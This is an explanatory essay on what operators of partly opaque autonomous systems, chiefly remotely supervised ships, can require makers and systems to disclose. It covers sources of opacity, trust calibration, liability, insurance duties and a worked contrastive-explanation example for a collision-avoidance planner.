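# What Operators Can Require Partly Opaque Autonomous Systems to Disclose

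## Opacity, operators and kinds of disclosure

An autonomous system is partly opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot fully trace how one leads to the other. Many ships, cars, aircraft, robots and language models are now partly opaque. The operator of such a system is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for its use. For a ship, this can be the master, someone at a console on shore, or the company that runs the fleet. The maker is whoever designs, trains or supplies the system. Operators are responsible for conduct they cannot fully trace, so they depend on disclosure, which here means any information about the system that the system itself, its maker or its operator passes to someone else. What an operator can reasonably ask for depends a good deal on why the information is missing.

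In July 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. Reuters reported in August that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the idle one on its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another boat had accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat pulling it. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), someone had accidentally sent a command that switched the engine on. A single anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

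A supervisor on shore knows very little about a stopped boat. The display shows that it has stopped, but not why. Its software may have detected a hazard and stopped on purpose, a program may have crashed, the radio link may have failed, or a colleague may have sent the wrong command. The supervisor also cannot tell whether the boat will start again by itself, or whether the software on nearby boats has registered it as an obstacle. The supervisor largely lacks what researchers call situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) gives the usual definition: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The supervisor can perceive some of the boat's situation but can hardly comprehend it or project what will happen next.

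### How an autonomous ship works, and where people sit

An autonomous ship navigates in four stages, much like a self-driving car: sensing, interpreting, planning and acting. Cameras, laser rangefinders, microphones, weather instruments and satellite positioning first collect data about the ship and the water around it. Software then combines the data and classifies the objects in them, often with neural networks, to work out where the ship is and what other vessels are doing. Next, the software compares possible routes and picks one. Finally, a control program turns the chosen route into rudder and thrust commands and feeds the result back to the earlier stages.

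The planner used in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the planning stage and is common in maritime research. It generates candidate trajectories by adding a fixed change of speed and course to what the autopilot would otherwise do, and predicts where each would take the ship relative to the traffic. It then adds up seven costs for each candidate, including the risk of collision, breaches of the COLREGs (the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea) and departures from the planned speed and course. The planner selects the candidate with the lowest total, τ* = argmin φ(S, τ), where S is the traffic situation, τ a candidate trajectory and φ the sum of the costs. The ship follows that trajectory for five seconds, then the planner repeats the calculation.

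The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, grades ships by autonomy, from those with automated decision support and a crew, through remotely controlled ships with or without seafarers on board, to fully autonomous ones. Zhang and colleagues note that people on shore monitor even fully autonomous ships and take over when the automation fails. They work in a remote operations centre, where they either steer the ship in real time (remote control) or watch and step in when needed (remote supervision). For the planner above, stepping in means approving the proposed manoeuvre or taking command.

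Some operators plan to spread that attention thinly. Krogness (2026), in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes uncrewed vessels that notify navigators on shore when they need support. Zhang and colleagues discuss a proposal for one person to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes on each ship every hour. Each ship would then go unwatched for fifty minutes, during which a planner on a five-second cycle would run 600 times. In the same review, they find that it is difficult to monitor even one uncrewed ship properly with current displays. Closer watching would not help much either, because people are bad at it. According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the annual report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that under-stimulated watchkeepers find other things to do.

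Others sit further back. Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed survey vessels, explains in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that the person making a decision may be in the remote centre, in a client's office or next to specialists who are processing the data. The maker may be in the room too. Under the "data-as-a-service" contracts that MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) describes, the supplier owns the vessel, controls the mission and sells the client only the survey results, so maker and operator are the same company and the client is the one left asking questions. The opposite arrangement is harder. In the Navy's tests two rival firms had built the boats that collided, and other companies supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. An operator there may have to put one question to several makers, each of which knows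 only its own part. (The same article notes that the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code for autonomous ships took effect in July 2026, as a non-mandatory text.)

### Four sources of opacity

Operators cannot see some of a system's workings because nobody can. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls such components opaque in principle. Training sets the internal weights, and the developers may then be unable to tell which parts of the program come from their own choices and which from statistical patterns in the data. Demanding a full account from the maker is pointless because the maker does not have one. The maker does have evidence about behaviour, such as test results under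 stated conditions and a description of the training data. It may also offer tools that generate explanations, but someone has to check whether those explanations are true.

Wood and Rebera put more weight on the people who use the system. Writing mainly about the military, they argue that people with trained judgment and good character can use systems they do not fully understand, provided they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the system does. So although Wood and Rebera expect little from machine explanations, their position still requires somebody to disclose something about the system. They also show why autonomy makes opacity more dangerous. If an opaque program wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard can look at the video and drop the matter. But if the same program controls a weapon beyond radio range, there may be nobody who can stop it.

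Complexity is a different obstacle, because people can understand each part of a system and still be unable to follow the whole. Each of the seven costs in the collision planner has a plain meaning, yet Jose and colleagues say that the causal logic of an avoidance manoeuvre is often hard to convey to a navigator. Interactions between programs from different suppliers make the problem worse. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adopts a scheme from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who proposes experts as the remedy for governments and judges. The same remedy suits a company buying a fleet. But expert review takes time, and Wood and Rebera point out that makers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Nor does such a review help a supervisor with a ship closing from starboard, who needs the relevant reason already picked out. Jose and colleagues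 do this with contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with a named alternative. Their program finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by most and displays only that, for instance the distance at which the two ships would pass.

With trade secrecy, the information exists but someone is withholding it. The standard example is COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts to score defendants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that COMPAS is a statistical model any trained reviewer could assess, but trade-secret protection prevents the assessment. Because withholding the information is a choice, ordinary law can remove the barrier through mandatory disclosure, access for auditors or exceptions to trade-secret rules. A ship operator can also use the purchase contract to require disclosure, at least before signing it.

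The last source of opacity is the communication link. Data from a ship can arrive late, degraded or not at all, and Zhang and colleagues report that delay and poor images make it harder for remote operators to understand a situation. Even a fully explainable system is opaque to a supervisor who isn't receiving its data. The remedies are engineering and planning measures: a second link, an onboard recorder, and a rule, known to the operator before departure, for what the ship does when contact fails.

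Other work classifies opacity differently. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates opacity due to secrecy, technical illiteracy and the character of machine learning itself. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, a matter of power, from a "standard" kind that comes from the processing method and a "deep" kind that concerns informational content. A classification for systems at sea has to include lost links, but neither of these does, probably because their cases are things like credit scoring, spam filters and automated decisions about people, where distance hardly matters.

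In practice, several sources of opacity overlap, and a maker can cite one to hide another. "It is a neural network" is a fair reply to a request for a complete causal account of one manoeuvre, but it doesn't justify withholding test results, which exist whether or not anyone can interpret the network.

### What an operator can be told, and when

Jose and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability, using terms they take from Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness. Transparency means showing what the system perceives and what it is doing, and in most maritime work also what it plans to do next. Explainability concerns the objectives and reasoning behind those actions. A chart showing the planned track provides transparency. A note that the ship is turning to starboard because a smaller turn would bring it too close to a ferry is a partial explanation.

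Definitions of transparency vary, and the difference can matter in a contract. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents the draft of IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on transparency that defines the term much more broadly than Endsley does. The draft's definition covers any transfer of information from the system or its designers that is honest, bears on the causes of the behaviour and comes in a form the recipient can understand. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. A live display of tracks and targets may satisfy a clause that requires "transparency" in Endsley's sense, but the draft's definition may also require the maker to disclose records of its development decisions. The honesty condition is a good one, but a maker can still honestly pass on an explanation that sounds right and is not faithful, meaning that it does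 not identify what actually produced the behaviour.

Disclosure before use covers the system's limits and the evidence for them: the conditions in which the maker has tested it, the failures the maker found, and what the ship does when it meets something outside those conditions. For safety certifiers, the draft standard starts with documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels, it may add source code and the origin of training data.

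During use, the operator needs to know the system's status, what it intends to do and, where there is time, why. To provide that time, Jose and colleagues run their planner forward in simulation, so that the supervisor receives the explanation before the ship begins the manoeuvre and can still reject it.

Winfield and colleagues consider a counterpart to the aircraft flight recorder essential. They would like its logs to give investigators details of the system's internal decision process after an event, as well as of the events around it.

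These kinds of disclosure cannot replace one another. A log would help explain why the boat off California stalled, but it could not have kept the second boat away from it. A status message could have helped at the time, if the link was working. With the link down, the operator would have had only what they had learned beforehand, perhaps that this software halts the engine when two position sensors disagree.

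### Refusals, non-answers and failures

A stopped ship is one example of a wider problem, in which an operator sends an instruction or waits for a proposal and does not get what they expected. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Event | What the operator receives | What the operator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned refusal | Notice that the system will not carry out the instruction, with the ground, such as shallow water on the ordered course | The instruction arrived, and the operator can check the ground against the chart |
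| Unexplained refusal | Notice that the system will not carry it out, and nothing more | The instruction arrived and some part of the system is running; the ground is unknown |
| Non-answer | Silence, an empty status message or a stop without notice | Very little, perhaps not even whether the instruction arrived |
| Technical failure that resembles one of these | The same signals, produced by a crashed program, a faulty sensor or a dead link | Nothing reliable without a log or an independent check |

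The faults in the last row can make the disclosures in the other rows unreliable. A faulty depth sensor can cause a ship to refuse an instruction and give a clear but false reason, and a dead link looks exactly like a ship that has nothing to report. A reason is therefore most useful when the operator can check it against something else.

Zhang and colleagues list several situations that can arise in remote operation. After an alarm, the operator waits for a fixed period while the system tries to produce a solution. In one situation, the system has detected the hazard but has no proposal. In another, only the operator has noticed the hazard, and in a third, nobody has. A screen that showed only proposals would be blank in all three. A short message that the system has detected a hazard but found no solution would distinguish the first situation from the other two, and it requires no insight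 into a neural network. According to the same review, a supervisor who guesses wrong may take over unnecessarily, fail to take over, or take over at the wrong moment.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

How people respond to such events depends partly on trust, a word researchers use more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a proposed turn. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An officer who trusts a system may still steer by hand because there is no time to engage it, and a supervisor watching five other ships may rely on a system they distrust.

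Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They connect overtrust with misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and distrust with disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

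When trust rises after a new disclosure, it may have become better or worse calibrated, so the rise alone doesn't show an improvement. A fairer test measures operators' decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe one, based on signal detection theory, that counts how often operators rightly accept the automation, rightly reject it, wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. On this test, a supervisor who approves every manoeuvre makes no wrong rejections but wrongly accepts every bad manoeuvre.

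Calibration also has to be specific. A collision-avoidance system may handle open water well and a crowded harbour badly, so a single level of trust would be wrong for at least one of them. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. Such trust requires information about the system's parts. A supervisor whose boat has stopped three times without sending a message can trust the boat less, but has no grounds for singling out the sensor, the planner or the radio link.

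## What an operator can reasonably require: the arguments

The usual case for telling operators more starts from responsibility, and it has four steps:

1. The operator answers for what the system does.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee or correct.
3. Foreseeing and correcting a system's behaviour takes information that the operator does not automatically have.
4. So whoever has that information must give it to the operator, or else stop holding the operator responsible.

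The argument mostly works, but it supports a narrower demand than "explain everything".

### Testing the argument from responsibility

"Answers for" is ambiguous. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separates role responsibility, which means having certain duties, from causal responsibility, which depends on how much a person's actions influenced the outcome. Liability and moral responsibility are distinct from both. A supervisor watching six ships has role responsibility for all of them but perhaps almost no causal responsibility for what one of them did in the last minute.

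Maritime law is fairly strict about liability. Under the Hague and Hague-Visby Rules, the dominant treaties on cargo carried by sea, a carrier is liable when a contractor it hired to make the ship fit for sea is negligent, even if the carrier chose reliable experts or could not check their work (Carey, 2026, *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*). The International Maritime Organization also insists that every autonomous ship have a human master, who may be on shore and may be master of several ships at once.

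The second step is true of blame but not of liability. A law could make operators pay for every loss as a condition of using such ships, whatever they had been told. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers a similar idea, which is to hold people responsible because they chose to carry out the activity through AI. It also cites Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only when the same entity has knowledge and control at the same time. With autonomous systems, often nobody has both. The philosopher Matthias called this a responsibility gap. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarises him, self-learning machines can leave no one who can suitably be held responsible. Others doubt that responsibility is ever missing. An operator can leave that dispute open, because even a company that is liable whatever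 happens must decide whether to sail, on which route and with what insurance, and it cannot decide well without knowing what tends to go wrong.

An operator needs different information to foresee a system's failures than to correct them. Test results and a list of known failures are enough to foresee that a camera system will miss small wooden boats in low sun, even if the operator doesn't know which weights in the network cause the error. To correct a system, the operator needs to know its current status, its next move and some idea of the reason, and also needs a way to intervene. Without a way to intervene, the information is of little use, as in Wood and Rebera's case of a weapon beyond radio range. An operator who argues from responsibility should therefore ask for a working stop command before asking for explanations.

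A fair division of responsibility would make the maker answer for defects and for limits it knew about, or should have found, and did not disclose. The operator would answer for using the system outside the disclosed limits. The maker chose the training data and can repair every copy of the software, but it does not choose the voyage. If it tested its software in open water and said so, it can hardly answer for an operator who sends the ship through a crowded strait. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that manufacturers could be responsible if they left out proper safeguards, but also that developers may be unable to predict everything an opaque system will do. One drawback of this division is that every disclosure shifts some responsibility to the operator, so a maker has a motive to bury its warnings in a long annex.

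Contracts can instead put the risk on the owner. Carey quotes AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard agreement that the shipping association BIMCO wrote for companies managing autonomous ships. The manager pays the owner only for losses that result solely from the negligence or wilful default of the manager or its subcontractors, and in most cases no more than ten times the annual fee. The manager is largely free of liability for mistakes by the "crew", a term that includes the remote operators. An owner who outsources the remote operations centre on these terms keeps most of the risk but has less direct access to information, and should negotiate for access to logs and test results before signing.

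### Limits on a reasonable demand

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen add that explainability should meet certain conditions before anyone makes it a moral or legal requirement, and that it often fails to meet them. Both objections apply to requiring causal accounts of individual outputs, but not to requiring test results.

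An explanation may also be plausible but false. This can be worse than no explanation for people who have to act on it, because they stop looking for the real cause. Researchers can test whether an explanation reflects how the system actually reached its output, but a supervisor at a console cannot, so the operator should ask the maker for the test results along with the explanation tool.

The time available to act also limits how useful an explanation can be. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the purpose of an explanation is to give the person using the system control, by letting them accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. He also cites research on automated driving, where people may be unable to understand the situation in time to act. In a three-minute emergency, an explanation that takes four minutes to read can't help the operator control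 the system, though it may be very useful for that purpose later.

Makers also object on grounds of security and trade secrecy. Security is a serious concern when one centre controls several ships. Carey notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyber-attack shut down operations at the shipping company Maersk for ten days, at an estimated cost of $250 million to $300 million. Someone who knows which sensor readings make a ship stop could use them to stop it. That risk justifies restricting who sees such details, but an independent inspector can still read them under a confidentiality agreement. Most of what a supervisor needs is much less sensitive, since a message such as "Declined: depth" reveals almost nothing about how the software works.

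### Reliability instead of explanation

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is a mistake. Alex John London argues this from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). As *The Deception of Certainty* recounts, he points out that doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked, while treatments based on a causal theory sometimes turned out to be wrong. Rigorous evidence that a treatment works is therefore a better guide than a theory of why it works. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his warning that patients suffer when people put explanation above "careful, empirical validation". Applied to shipping, this means that money for explanation tools would be better spent on sea trials.

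Robbins reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. In his view, decisions that can do no harm need no explanation. One example is Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrests on average 30 seconds faster than human operators, with 93 per cent accuracy compared with their 73 per cent. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone, because a caller whose case it misses is no worse off than without it.

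For harmful decisions, he argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. Anyone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations.

The catch is weaker than it looks, because knowing which reasons are acceptable is much easier than detecting when they apply. A mariner can tell that "the system took a buoy for a ship" is a bad reason to turn, but could not write a program that recognises buoys. Robbins's distinction is still useful on a ship, where the planner and the perception software are different programs. The planner that Jose and colleagues used adds up costs that people wrote down, so an operator can ask which cost decided a turn. The neural network that classifies objects in the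 camera image has no such list, so the operator has to judge it mainly on its test record.

London's comparison with medicine also has its limits, because a supervisor often shares decisions with the ship in a way that a patient does not with a drug. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) builds its reply to London on this difference. It accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes count, then shows that an accurate system can fail to improve them because people use it badly. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86 per cent of the time, but people who saw its answers scored 53.9 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for people without it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those given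 an AI with 85 per cent accuracy did worse than those given one with 75 per cent, apparently because they made less effort. The same could happen with Cortis. If an emergency operator takes its silence to mean that all is well, a missed case may leave the caller worse off after all.

Buijsman admits that common explanation methods, such as showing which inputs weighed most, bring little or no improvement. In a few studies, though, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. The evidence is thin, and findings about hotel reviews may not apply to collision avoidance, but it favours explanations that an operator can verify quickly.

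A good test record is also little evidence that a system was right in a particular case. In Robbins's own example, the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient, and her record does not show that leaving it there was right. Testing may also miss some oddities. Buijsman cites a Tesla that mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. Engineers could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but subtler errors are harder to trace, and an error is harder to fix when its cause is unknown.

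*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts the common defence of opaque systems that people are black boxes too, but notes that one can talk to a human decision-maker and probe the decision. For example, a ship's master who doubts the officer of the watch can ask what the officer saw, look through the same window, and ask again.

Buijsman would still allow opaque systems in roles where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. In one of his examples, a hospital system suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors then diagnose from the test results. A ship could use the same arrangement for route planning, with software that points out hazards and an officer who chooses the route. The arrangement cannot work for a planner that picks a new trajectory every five seconds with nobody watching. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical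 Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds the case against opaque algorithms compelling where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole.

The public may agree with London in some settings. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two citizens' juries cared more about accuracy relative to explanation in healthcare than in areas such as recruitment and criminal justice. But neither jury considered ships, and the difference may come partly from the witnesses, since the healthcare sessions heard from people whom the AI's decisions would directly affect and the other sessions heard from people who used the systems.

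An operator can accept most of London's argument and still need reasons from the system. Validation should determine whether a system goes to sea. Once it is at sea, the supervisor has to handle the cases where its track record doesn't help, and even a fleet with a 99.9 per cent success rate will produce some.

### Building interpretable systems from the start

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead design models for high-stakes decisions that are interpretable in themselves. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position. It argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable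 model. It also counts proprietary models as black boxes, so even a simple formula is a black box if its maker keeps it secret.

If Rudin is right, the operator should complain much earlier, when buying the system. Buijsman reports that several empirical studies found no clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which weakens the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. London objects instead that interpretable models often take far longer to train. That burden falls on the maker, and it is not obviously a reason for the operator to accept more risk.

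Perception is the harder problem for ships. Rudin's example applications include computer vision, but that doesn't show that an interpretable model can match a neural network at spotting a kayak in rain and glare. An operator can require the maker to show which interpretable alternatives it tried for each safety-critical component and how much worse they performed. If the maker tried none, its claim that opacity was necessary is unsupported. An interpretable model may still be too big for anyone to read during an emergency, so operators who buy one still need short messages.

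### What the operator owes to others

People near the ship can make the same argument against the operator. They bear the consequences of the ship's behaviour, and they can foresee or avoid them only if someone tells them enough. The information the operator owes them depends on what they can do with it.

A crew member or visiting technician needs to know which machinery may start without warning and how to stop it. The master of a nearby vessel needs to know what the ship will do next and how to reach a person who can change it, but doesn't need the weights in the ship's planner. Authorities need to know the ship's operating limits, receive prompt reports when it exceeds them, and have access to the logs.

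Injured people are the last to need reasons, and they may have the strongest claim to them. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) warns that when many parties share in designing and running an AI system, injured people may be unable to identify anyone accountable, which can harm their autonomy and violate their rights. Carey (2023) points out in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* that autonomous ships will not remove liability in contract or tort, including towards third parties. But a claim is hard to pursue when the other side has all the data. For this reason, Carey prefers to put the burden of proof in cargo disputes on the carrier, which has the voyage records and sensor data. The same reasoning seems to apply to a fisherman whose boat has been struck by an autonomous ship.

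An operator that cannot explain what its system did can still disclose what it knows, say which questions remain open and press the maker for answers. After an accident, a confident guess is not acceptable, even if it later turns out to be right, but the operator can acceptably say, "We do not yet know why the ship turned, and we have suspended this software version."

### Does due diligence reach hidden software behaviour?

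The Hague and Hague-Visby Rules require the carrier to use due diligence (reasonable care) to make the ship seaworthy before it leaves, meaning fit for the voyage and the cargo. Carey argues that for autonomous ships this duty has to cover the remote operations centre, its operators and its cybersecurity. It is less certain whether the duty covers a fault hidden in the software.

The leading test comes from *The Muncaster Castle*, an English case of 1961. Lord Radcliffe held that the carrier's responsibility begins when the ship comes into the carrier's "orbit". From then on the carrier must inspect with care and skill and fix anything "fairly discoverable". The carrier is not at fault for bad work that someone concealed before then and that reasonable care could not have detected. Baird Maritime's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that Sir Richard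 Aikens, a judge, has applied this test to a computer-made passage plan. Aikens suggests that if the plan is defective because the owner bought defective software, the owner could say that the defect arose outside its orbit.

In *The CMA CGM Libra*, a ship ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen. The UK Supreme Court, in a judgment by Lord Hamblen (*Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, 2021), held the owners to their duty because their own master and officers had prepared the defective passage plan. By analogy, an owner whose staff configure the planning software, or install an update while the ship is in service, would find it harder to blame events outside its orbit. No court appears in these sources to have decided that point.

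The judge Sir Nigel Teare distinguishes two kinds of software error. If a defect in the program caused the error, the ship was presumably unseaworthy, but the carrier is in breach only if it could and should have found the defect before sailing. If the AI simply made a mistake, a court might treat that as negligent navigation by the computer and excuse the carrier, as the Hague Rules do when the crew navigates negligently. On this view, the carrier is liable only for a defect it should have found. It is therefore safer when errors are harder to trace to defects, which is a poor incentive for an industry buying opaque software. Carey doubts that courts would extend the exception to software, which is not a master, mariner, pilot or servant.

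She also doubts that a software fault would count as a latent defect, another excuse in the Rules. However, a carrier that ran diagnostic tests and kept its system updated and secure might be able to use this excuse for faults in cargo-handling software. Other lawyers she cites think it unreasonable to expect a carrier to check every line of code, and note that perhaps no human could understand a machine-learning system anyway.

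Due diligence probably covers hidden behaviour that competent testing would have exposed, but not behaviour that no reasonable inspection could have found. The boundary depends partly on what the operator asked for. A carrier that never requested the maker's list of known failures will struggle to argue that a fault on that list was undiscoverable.

### Does fair disclosure to insurers reach it?

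In most commercial contracts, each side may keep what it knows to itself, but insurance is an exception. Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more questions (Simmons & Simmons, *The Insurance Act 2015*, 2026). A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk (Davey, *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, 2025).

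A shipowner cannot disclose behaviour that nobody has discovered, and the duty does not seem to require it. But the owner knows that a learned component steers the ship, knows which conditions the maker did not test, and knows that the ship stopped three times last month for no reason anyone could find. A prudent insurer would probably want to know all of this. The duty covers symptoms even when their cause is unknown, and the words "ought to know" may also cover test results that the owner could have requested but did not.

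The Act requires a presentation that is reasonably clear and accessible, so sending the insurer every log file will not satisfy the duty. Davey traces this rule to the Law Commissions' worry about businesses "dumping" undigested data on insurers. Operators might copy the rule into their contracts with makers, since a supervisor or fleet manager is even less able to make sense of such data than an underwriter.

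Software may change during the life of a policy. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the duty applies again when the parties vary the contract, but only to changes in risk that are relevant to the variation. A software update that leaves the policy unchanged would not trigger the duty, so an insurer that wants to be told when navigation software is retrained should require this in the policy. Owners may also be wrong to assume that their policies cover hidden software faults, since Carey says that current hull and machinery policies do not treat such faults as latent defects.

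### A constructed example: the declined waypoint

In this invented example, a small cargo ship is sailing along a coast at 10 knots under remote supervision. Its draught is 5.0 metres, and the company has set the software to keep at least 1.5 metres of water under the keel. A ferry is approaching, and the supervisor orders the ship to a waypoint closer to the shore to make room. The ship stays on its course. At one place on the way to the waypoint, the water is only 5.8 metres deep, which would leave 0.8 metres under the keel. The supervisor has three minutes before the two vessels are uncomfortably close, and in that time the ship will travel half a nautical mile.

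| Reply from the ship | What the supervisor can do in three minutes |
|---|---|
| Silence | Send the order again, test the link, warn the ferry that the ship may not be under control |
| "Unable" | Stop resending; guess at another waypoint, slow down or take manual control |
| "Unable: depth, from chart and tide" | Check the chart, then choose a deeper waypoint or slow down |
| "Unable: 0.8 m under keel, minimum 1.5 m. Waypoint 400 m further out gives 2.3 m. Accept?" | Check that the alternative clears the ferry, then accept it or choose another |
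| Full internal trace | Very little, unless someone else can search it |

"Unable" is better than silence because it shows that the order arrived, but it could lead to the worst outcome in the table. A supervisor who suspects a software fault may take manual control and steer the ship along the ordered track into the shallow water. Adding a one-word reason code would prevent this. The code takes up hardly any data, so it can get through a bad link, and if it includes its source, the supervisor knows where to check it.

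The reply with an alternative saves the most time, but a tired supervisor may press "accept" without looking. The software may have no information about the ferry company's radio request or the yacht race that starts in ten minutes. The message should therefore show the alternative on the chart beside the ferry's predicted track. It should also show whether the supervisor may override the limit, because in an emergency 0.8 metres of water may be a better choice than a collision.

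Suppose the planner compares 50 trajectories every five seconds and calculates seven costs for each. A full trace of three minutes would contain 12,600 cost figures. Nobody can read that many at a console, but an investigator or the maker could use them later, so the ship should save the trace to an onboard recorder and send the short reply.

The depth code is also easy to make truthful, because a written rule rejected the waypoint and the software can report that rule. If the ship had rejected the waypoint because its camera network detected an obstacle, it could truthfully report "obstacle, camera, bearing 040" but might be unable to report why the network detected one. If the screen also showed the camera image, the supervisor could look for the obstacle.

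## Whether explanations from opaque systems are true: technical tests

Written rules and costs, like the depth rule in the waypoint example, can be read directly. But a maker who gives reasons for what a learned component does needs experiments to show that those reasons are true.

### A planner whose reasons can be read

The planner that Jose and colleagues used adds up the costs of each route τ in a traffic situation S:

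φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), over every cost f in the set F.

This makes explanation easy, because anyone can subtract one route's costs from another's, item by item, and see where the difference comes from. That comparison would be impossible if a neural network blended the costs.

The program compares the chosen route τ* with two others. One is the original route, which the autopilot would have followed anyway. For the other, somebody names a type of manoeuvre, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed, and the program takes the cheapest candidate of that type:

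τ_alt = argmin φ(S, τ), over the candidates of the named type.

The supervisor therefore sees the best available version of "why not just slow down?" rather than one that is easy to dismiss. In their study, Jose and colleagues chose the type of manoeuvre themselves.

The program then lists the costs on which the chosen route does better than the comparison route τ′, and keeps the one with the largest saving:

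F_exp = { f in F : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

f_exp = argmin [ f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′) ], over the costs in F_exp.

The second formula takes a minimum because savings are negative numbers. Finally, the program translates the winning cost into terms that mariners use. It expresses collision risk as the distance at the closest point of approach, which is the shortest distance between the two ships if both follow their predicted tracks. It expresses a breach of the COLREGs as the number of the rule broken, and the costs of leaving the planned speed or course as an offset from the plan. The program puts the result into a fixed sentence.

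In an example with invented costs, reduced from seven to five, a ferry is crossing ahead and the planner has chosen a turn to starboard.

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Original route | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Departure from planned course | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from the previous command | 6 | 0 | 5 |
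| **Total** | **28** | **75** | **31** |

Compared with the original route, the turn scores 50 better on collision risk and 15 better on the COLREGs, so the message mentions collision risk: "Passes the ferry at 0.5 nautical miles instead of 0.1." Compared with slowing down, the turn scores better on only one measure, so the message reads: "Keeps planned speed instead of losing 5 knots."

### What the message leaves out

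Both messages are faithful because each names a cost that affected the planner's choice, but the second is still misleading. Slowing down would have carried less collision risk and needed no change of course, and its total was only three points worse. A supervisor who reads "keeps planned speed" doesn't learn that the ship is giving up some safety to stay on schedule. The formula for F_exp always omits such trade-offs because it discards every cost on which the rejected route was better. An operator could ask for one more line giving the largest cost that counts against the chosen route and the difference between the totals.

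The message also leaves out the weights, such as how many penalty points someone decided to assign for each knot of lost speed. If that weight had been a fifth lower, slowing down would have received 27 points and the planner would have chosen it. The weights are ordinary settings that the maker knows, so an operator can ask for them before the ship sails.

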